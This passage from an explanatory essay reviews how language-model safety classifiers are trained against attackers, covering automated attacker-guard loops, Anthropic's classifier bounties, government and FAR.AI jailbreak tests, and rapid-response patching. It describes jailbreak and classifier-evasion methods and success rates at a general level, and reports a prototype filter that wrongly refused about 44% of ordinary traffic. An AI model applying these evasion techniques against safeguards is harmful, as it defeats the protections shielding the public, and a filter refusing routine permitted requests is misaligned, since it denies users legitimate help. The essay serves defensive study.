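Third, the judge may have information that the classifier will never get. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) trains a guard to decide, before an AI agent acts, whether the action would break a policy. During training, the researchers carry out the action in an isolated test environment, even if the guard would have blocked it. A language model then labels the action using evidence of what happened, while the guard sees only what was known beforehand. Using a larger model or a better prompt for the guard would not give it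 that evidence.

Finally, making a hidden fault can be easier than finding one. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), one model alters a correct step in a chain of reasoning to make it wrong, and another has to find the error. Someone who changes one digit in the answer to a correct multiplication knows the answer is now wrong without doing any arithmetic, but the person checking it has to do the calculation. Similarly, a writer who starts with an injury and disguises it knows it is there, while the reader has to infer it.

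Recent experiments with language models that answer users also count against the strict version of the argument. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that training a single model to play both attacker and defender made it safer. The paper still recommends a separate classifier to monitor requests and answers, partly because the model has also learned to attack. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters against attackers with 7 billion and 14 billion. Training sharply reduced the share of successful attacks, and the larger attacker produced the more robust defender. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know more than its target to be useful, although it helps if it does.

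### People find the failure and models multiply it

Most of the practical work divides the job between people and models. The rewriting tool suggested words to human attackers, and the German project on hate speech gave its annotators candidate texts to check or adapt. Bartolo and colleagues later used human-written adversarial questions to train a model that wrote synthetic ones in larger numbers.

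*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor updates a classifier that checks requests to language models and the models' answers. When a new threat gets past the classifier, Sangfor's security team confirms it and assembles at least 30 examples. Several language models turn these into about 4,000 training texts, half harmful and half harmless. Another stage checks the labels, using instructions written for that threat. It keeps every text that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and discards many of the easy ones. Sangfor then retrains the classifier on the remaining texts and the data from earlier rounds.

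A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Doing the same job by hand took 40 to 90 hours. One round dealt with requests for help with gambling. On a test set drawn mostly from real customer traffic, the original classifier caught 42.6% of the harmful texts and wrongly rejected 17.8% of the harmless ones. After training, it caught 98.9% and wrongly rejected 1.5%. A stricter threshold would have raised both rates, so the classifier had learned to tell harmful texts from harmless ones.

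But fixing one kind of failure did little for the next. The classifier's F1 on the sixth threat, a way of disguising harmful requests, rose only from 58.0 to 68.7 over the first five rounds, none of which dealt with that threat. It reached 97.0 after the round that did. People, including customers, had to notice each threat before the system could learn to detect it, although the system also flags clusters of unusual traffic for people to review.

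The system closed 14 of 15 new threats in its first two months. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The system failed on it twice, and people had to take over. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages and could not write good ones, which is the problem with shared knowledge that the team had worried about earlier.

### Training a guard and its attacker together

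Other groups run the whole process without people. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with about two million labelled texts in four languages, more than 80% of them English. An 8-billion-parameter generator rewrote each text up to eight times, with instructions not to change whether it was harmful. When a 0.5-billion-parameter classifier got a rewrite wrong, the researchers added that rewrite to its training data with the original label. They then retrained the classifier from scratch and trained the generator to prefer the kind of rewrite that had fooled the classifier.

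This method keeps only the apparent errors, so it is exposed to the labelling problem described above. The researchers filter the generated data to limit this problem. Their classifier's average F1 on six English test sets was 74.9, compared with 63.4 for a Meta classifier sixteen times its size, though the larger one did better on two of the six. Most of the improvement during the loop came in French, German and Spanish, which made up 87% of the first batch of new texts, so the generator may have helped mainly by filling gaps in the data rather than by finding subtle failures.

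Deng and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the two models settle into an equilibrium in which neither can do better by changing on its own. The quantity they compete over is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim p_\phi}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid \tilde x)\right]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters and $\phi$ for the generator's. The first term is the classifier's average loss on the rewrites $\tilde x$, whose correct label is $y$. The second term penalises the generator for moving away from $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best the generator can do is to write each text with a probability proportional to

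$$p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde x)\; e^{\,\text{loss}/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 1, the generator would therefore write an injurious text that scores 1% (a loss of about 4.6) at most about 100 times as often as the starting model would. If the starting model would write it once in a trillion tries, the generator would write it no more than once in ten billion. The equilibrium is a guarantee against this generator, which hardly ever writes strange texts like the one about exploding eyes, but a human attacker faces no penalty for writing them.

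*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds a growing collection of attack strategies instead of retraining an attacking model. It gathers strategies from public sources, varies and combines them, and keeps those that work. Against Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, it succeeded on 99.7% of the harmful requests in one set, averaging fewer than three queries per request. The researchers then used the program to train an improved version of the guard, generating new attacks against the current version at every stage.

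They also trained comparison guards with the same budget and number of examples, which shows what each part of the loop contributed.

| Source of the training attacks | Harmful texts caught, average of nine test sets |
|---|---|
| Fixed set, written in advance by the final attacker | 89.6% |
| Fixed attacker with 100 strategies, attacking the current guard | 90.3% |
| Fixed attacker with 200 strategies, attacking the current guard | 92.5% |
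| Growing attacker that does not adapt to the guard | 91.7% |
| Growing attacker that adapts to the guard | 95.0% |

The guard trained in the full loop missed 5.0% of the harmful texts, less than half as many as the guard trained on a fixed set. Wallace and colleagues had found the same pattern with human attackers.

The improvement partly carried over to kinds of attack that the researchers had kept out of training. Their success rate fell from 54% against an early version of the guard to 26% against the final one. With an attacker limited to its first 50 strategies, it was still 49%. This is better evidence of general learning than the injury experiment provided, but a guard that fails against about a quarter of unfamiliar attacks is far from reliable enough for high-stakes use.

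Harmless training texts matter as much as the attacks. Qi and colleagues disguised harmless requests in the same ways as harmful ones, so that the guard could not learn to reject anything in disguise. The guard accepted 80% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. It accepted 59% when trained without the disguised harmless examples, and 25% when trained with no harmless examples at all. Both of these versions caught more harmful texts, so a developer who looked only at false negatives would have preferred them. *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes the same effect in another guard trained with its attacker. When the harmless examples were too plain, the guard wrongly rejected more harmless texts as it caught more harmful ones. *RvB* (2026), in which a guard gets new written rules after each successful attack, therefore tests every update on harmless queries.

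Labels cause the least trouble when a program can check what happened. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) develops a guard for AI agents that use tools, such as one that pays bills. The attacker reads the guard's explanation for each refusal and adapts to it. A program then checks the simulated world to see whether the harm occurred, so neither side can win with text that only looks like a success. The guard and attacker both improve by revising written guidelines, while their model parameters stay fixed. After four rounds on 65 hand-written pairs of tasks, the guard faced a different attacking model on new tasks, with five attempts at each. The attacker succeeded on 14.1% of the new tasks, compared with 78.4% with no guard and 55.0% with the best competing guard.

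### Are people still better attackers?

Direct comparisons only partly support the view of Rando and colleagues that people attack language models better than software does. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated attempts at the same security challenges and found that automated ones succeeded more often on most of them. The automated attempts did best on challenges that required systematic exploration, though people sometimes did better when a new idea was needed.

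Human attackers also did much better than software in another comparison, though the figures are second-hand, from a review quoted in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026). Against one defence for language models, people succeeded on 51.7% of harmful requests and a combination of automated attacks succeeded on 8.3%. The rates were 75.4% for people and 10.0% for the automated attacks against a second defence, and 87.9% and 68.3% against a third. If these figures are right, a developer who tested the first defence only with software would have underestimated the human attackers' success rate by a factor of about six.

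*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why comparisons between human and automated attackers are hard to interpret. In an open competition, many entrants are beginners or submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average person looks much weaker than the best. Software may also make thousands of attempts in the time a person needs for one, so counting attempts favours people, while counting hours favours software.

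People and software also find different failures. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often miss unnatural-looking inputs that software can find with access to the target model's internals, while automated methods have failed to find some human-discovered strategies that work on many models. Once people have found a strategy, software can use it too. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) tested an attacking program with different sets of strategies. The program succeeded on 75% of its targets with strategies devised by people, 78% with strategies it had proposed itself, and 82% with both (86% according to another passage in the paper). The small gain from combining them suggests that the two sets worked on mostly the same targets.

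For adversarial training, it would be more useful to compare a guard trained on human attacks with one trained on automated attacks by having people try to fool both. Deng and colleagues tested their classifier on existing collections of texts. Qi and colleagues did the same and also tested theirs on automated attacks. One of Qi and colleagues' collections consists of attacks that people had posted online, and their guard caught 95.2% of these, up from 80.4% for the model it started from. But those people had written their attacks against other systems and could not see this guard's answers and try again.

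## What do the safeguards of 2025 and 2026 show?

Companies now protect their most capable language models with classifiers that screen requests and answers, and some pay people to attack these classifiers. Successful attackers report spending tens of hours to break the best ones, compared with half an hour for the injury filter, and most attackers never succeed. But developers train the classifiers mainly on text written by other models, and use human attacks mostly to test them and to find faults in their design. Skilled attackers can still break these systems, and by late 2025 the UK government's testers had broken every one they had examined.

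### A different definition of failure

The injury researchers counted a single missed sentence as a catastrophe. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2025 paper on filters that Anthropic built for its Claude models, sets an easier goal. The filters were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are attack strategies that get past a system's safeguards on most forbidden questions in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Anthropic reasoned that an attack that extracts one answer is of little use to a non-expert who wants to make a weapon, because that person needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong.

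Suppose making the weapon takes $N$ independent steps, and the attacker has a chance $p$ of getting a detailed answer about each. The chance of getting all $N$ answers is $p^N$. Anthropic's most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of ten test questions, which suggests a $p$ of 0.6. For ten steps, the chance of getting every answer would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%.

The paper offers a model of this kind only as an illustration. The model probably overstates the strength of the defence, because an attacker can keep retrying the questions that failed, and someone with scientific training could work out a missing step. The easier goal also doesn't suit harms for which one answer is enough.

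### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's researchers first wrote a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For example, the chemical part permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers for each category. Software produced more examples by translating these texts, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks, and another model generated further attacks. The researchers also added a large pool of harmless requests.

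This method avoids much of the labelling work, because each text's label follows from the category it was written for. It also makes the classifiers easy to update, since a new threat requires only a new rule and another round of text generation. Human attackers wrote none of the main training data, though the researchers had earlier learned from outside testers who attacked simpler versions.

The finished system had two classifiers. One checked the user's request. The other checked Claude's answer as Claude wrote it. After every token, it estimated how likely the full answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold.

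### What the attackers achieved

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimates that 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that worked on all ten forbidden questions, with smaller rewards for partial success, and paid out $95,000 in total. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The paper reports this as more than 3,000 hours, based on the lower end of the interval.

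None of the 113 reports they submitted got answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine reports got answers to more than six questions by that standard. When the answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report got more than five. The attack in one report had looked universal, but its author had benefited from a software error that let Claude continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers also thought the best attackers had mainly exploited the automatic grading, so the scores may overstate how much useful information the attackers got.

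Finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours is compatible with a true rate of about one per 1,600 hours. That would still be far better than the injury filter. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The story generator could replace a rejected sentence with another one, but a chatbot user whose harmless question is refused gets no answer.

The paper's much lower refusal figure belongs to a later version, which nobody attacked in the bounty programme.

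| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | Live attacks by invited people | Attacks composed by software from known methods |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Over 95% of attacks blocked, compared with 14% without classifiers |
| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
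| Extra computing cost | Not reported | 23.7% |

The 0.38-percentage-point increase represents about 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry. The later version was clearly practical to deploy and did well against stored attacks, but the 3,000 hours of human effort are weak evidence of how long it would have resisted human attackers.

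### A fault in the design

In its next round of testing, Anthropic found ways past this pair of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, explains that both classifiers labeled some harmful exchanges harmless because each processed too little of the exchange. The classifier that checked the answers was not given the questions, and some answers can't be understood without them.

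Dinan and colleagues had faced the same problem when their attackers began replying to a conversation. Here too, training on more examples of isolated answers could not have solved it.

The researchers therefore replaced the request classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question, and dropped the separate classifier for answers. They used the kind of classifier they had already trained on requests and let it keep reading as Claude answered, so they needed no new training method or examples. They had learned from the human attacks that the classifier needed to read the question and answer together, which they would not have learned from a training set of failed attacks.

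The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old classifier for answers, and it increased the compute needed for screening by about 50%. Some of the improvement may have come from the larger model rather than the added context.

Attacks that get past the classifiers also make the model's answers worse. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of very difficult science questions using two of the attacks. It answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, but only 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attack that gets past a classifier may therefore yield instructions that don't work, although the gap between the two results suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

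### Were the newer systems harder to break?

Anthropic then made the screening cheaper. Its third system has a small classifier check everything and pass about 10% of exchanges to a larger one. In the fourth, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude computes internally as it writes. Claude has to compute these numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier and combines the two scores as

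$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is each one's estimated probability of harm. If the probe's estimate is 90% and the classifier's is 20%, the combined estimate is about 64%. On about 7,000 exchanges written by human attackers, a probe and a classifier together did better than two ordinary classifiers, apparently because the probe makes different mistakes.

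For that test, the researchers used only attackers whose exchanges had never gone into training. Some other attackers' exchanges presumably had, so failures found by people do help train these classifiers. They also help set thresholds, as when the researchers adjusted the small classifier in the third system until it caught the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests.

Anthropic offered bounties for breaking all four systems. It counted a strategy as a high-risk failure if the strategy got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

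| System | High-risk failures | Queries by attackers | Failures per thousand queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
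| Probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The failure rate of the newest system is 3.7 times lower than that of the oldest, but it rests on a single failure. If the two systems were equally hard to break, each of their 14 failures would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the newest system's test, because that test had 22% of the queries. The chance that no more than one did so is

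$$0.778^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times 0.778^{13} \approx 0.15$$

A result this good would therefore happen about one time in seven without any real improvement. For the exchange classifier compared with the oldest system, the chance is about one in four.

The evidence for the redesign as a whole is better. The three systems that read questions and answers together had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, less than half the older design's rate, and the corresponding probability is about 0.045. This support is still modest, because nobody planned in advance to pool their results and one attacker can produce several related failures.

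The tests also differed in important ways. The oldest system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Opus 4, and the newest guarded Sonnet 4.5. For the last two tests, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, showed attackers the grading criteria for sample questions, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes probably helped the attackers. But Anthropic also reduced the rewards for less universal attacks, which may have led people to report fewer of them. We can't tell from the published figures which effect was larger.

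The reported times also need care because only one person broke the newest system. That took 30 hours, and Anthropic notes that no other system had lasted as long before its quickest failure. But the quickest of 13 successful attacks on one system will usually be faster than the only successful attack on another, even if the systems are equally strong. The newest system's time per failure was 1,736 hours, but with a single failure the true figure could be anywhere from about 300 hours to tens of thousands.

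As with the injury filter, the result depended on who was attacking. Bounty hunters found no strategy that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The fall in computation is much clearer, at almost thirtyfold from the oldest system to the newest. The fall in refusals is less impressive than the paper's comparison of 0.05% for the newest system with 0.38% in 2025 suggests. The paper's own implementation of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the newest. The newest system flags one query in 2,000, which is low enough for an application with users, unlike the refusal rate of the 2025 prototype.

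### Does it help to forbid only one thing?

The twenty-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues suggested that training on attacks works best in a narrow area. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent a language model from helping someone make a bomb, which sounds like a very narrow area. They counted an answer as a failure only if it gave a beginner enough new and accurate detail to build a lethal device. People made the final judgement, because a program that could judge perfectly would also be a perfect filter.

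They set each filter's threshold strictly enough to catch every successful attack in a test, then calculated how many harmless requests it would refuse. They considered a filter broken if it would refuse more than 5%. All five existing filters failed against at least one kind of attack. The best of them, built on the much more capable GPT-4o, would have refused only 0.24% of harmless requests to stop one kind of attack, but 100% to stop another.

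Wang and colleagues also trained three versions of GPT-3.5 to refuse a collection of 3,725 attacks. When a program produced similar attacks, the original model gave 338 suspicious answers and the three trained versions gave one in total, which turned out to be harmless. A different attack, which the researchers had found by hand, still succeeded against each trained version in one to six of ten attempts. Training protected the model mainly against attacks like those in the training data.

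Wang and colleagues' own filter used GPT-4o to reason through a checklist before deciding. In a public challenge, people found six ways past it in more than 3,000 attempts, and the researchers used these to improve its instructions. The filter then failed on one of 321 attacks from existing collections. That attack worked consistently, and the researchers had no threshold to tighten because the filter gave only yes or no answers. People can ask about even a narrow forbidden subject in many ways, and Wang and colleagues note that both they and Ziegler and colleagues aimed to avoid even one failure and that neither team succeeded.

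### How much effort does an expert need?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of the first and obtain answers about biological misuse. The second took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

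The increase is real progress, but the figure of 40 is rough because it compares only one attack on each system. The expert broke the first system with a publicly known jailbreak but needed a new one for the second. The ten minutes therefore includes the time spent finding and applying an existing jailbreak, but not the time someone else spent inventing it.

AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by then, but some recent models fell to basic public jailbreaks while others took specialists many hours to break. The same model could also be well protected against biological misuse and poorly protected elsewhere. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work companies put into their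 defences.

That work includes fixing what outside testers find. AISI says its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses, some of which made new universal jailbreaks possible. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Tests of newer models show the same unevenness. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four companies' models with 1,000 random combinations of known methods and 500 combinations chosen by experts. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an estimated cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. The experts' combinations raised the numbers to 385 and 231. Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

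Zero successes in 1,000 random attempts means fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations are likely to work. But FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, as most human attackers do. The test can therefore show that a model is badly protected, but passing it doesn't mean a persistent attacker would fail.

Human attackers also tested Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. An attacker claimed success shortly after the launch, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company did not accept it as a real jailbreak. A thousand hours without a success would be unsurprising even if attackers found one universal jailbreak per 400 hours on average.

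OpenAI reuses old failures as tests. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes how the model was tested, OpenAI says it checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work and also runs new automated attacks. On a set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse 8.5%. These figures come from stored attacks and cover only the model's own refusals, not the separate classifiers and monitoring that OpenAI adds.

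### Repairing failures quickly

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for new attacks and block each kind soon after it appears, rather than try to build a classifier that withstands every attack. This is adversarial training on attacks found in the real world.

Researchers retrained a guard model to block six kinds of jailbreak. For each kind, they used a language model to turn a single successful example into up to 1,000 variations aimed at other harmful requests, and trained the guard on these. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for further attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions that an attacker might try after the retraining. The guard refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

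Much of the improvement came from the variations. Without them, about 12% of attacks still succeeded on average across both tests, compared with 1.3% when the guard had trained on the full number of variations. Sangfor updates its classifier in much the same way.

Classifiers need updating. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from ten months of 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained it every week on new texts that it had labelled itself. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with no human labels after the first month.

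Self-labelling works only while attacks change gradually. If a completely new kind of attack appears, the detector labels it harmless and then trains on its own mistake. Piet and colleagues added a monitor that takes the suspicious part of a request, attaches it to questions known to be harmful, and checks whether the language model answers them. The monitor missed more jailbreaks overall (4.1%) than the detector, but it caught some new kinds that the detector had missed. The study assumed that attackers were not adapting to the detector, but a determined attacker would adapt.

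Fast repair can limit harm only after somebody has noticed an attack. Suppose attackers invent 12 kinds of jailbreak a year and use each one five times a day, and the developer takes two days to block each kind. Attackers then succeed 120 times a year. If the developer becomes ten times as fast, attackers succeed 12 times. That prevents 90% of the harm if each success produces a fraudulent email, but 12 successes are still far too many if a single one could cause a catastrophe. Peng and colleagues likewise warn that rapid response may be inadequate on its own if one harmful output can do serious damage.

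Many dangerous projects fall in between. If building a weapon takes weeks of help from a language model, a fix in the first few days could interrupt it. Attackers may also try a new jailbreak on something minor before using it for anything serious, which gives the developer a chance to notice it. Much depends on whether the people who discover a jailbreak report it.

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had reported getting it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model for all users. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July, after 19 days. The new classifier also flagged more harmless programming requests.

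In this case the delay was probably not dangerous, because Anthropic found that much weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The classifiers had been set to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the jailbreak let through only some of those requests. Ziegler had wished for a similar margin after the injury project.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, so a wide margin inconveniences users less than it would if flagged requests were refused outright. Anthropic reports in the system card that Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. The company also offers Fable 5's underlying model with fewer restrictions to selected organisations.

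Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale to decide which failures need the fastest repair. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, works on many tasks, takes little skill to use and is easy to discover. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer gets the lowest level, whatever its other scores. The injury researchers counted every failure equally.

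Anthropic later reduced the margin's effects on biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut switches to the weaker model on these questions by about 85%. The drop could come from a more accurate classifier, a looser boundary or both, and only new attacks on the updated version can show which.
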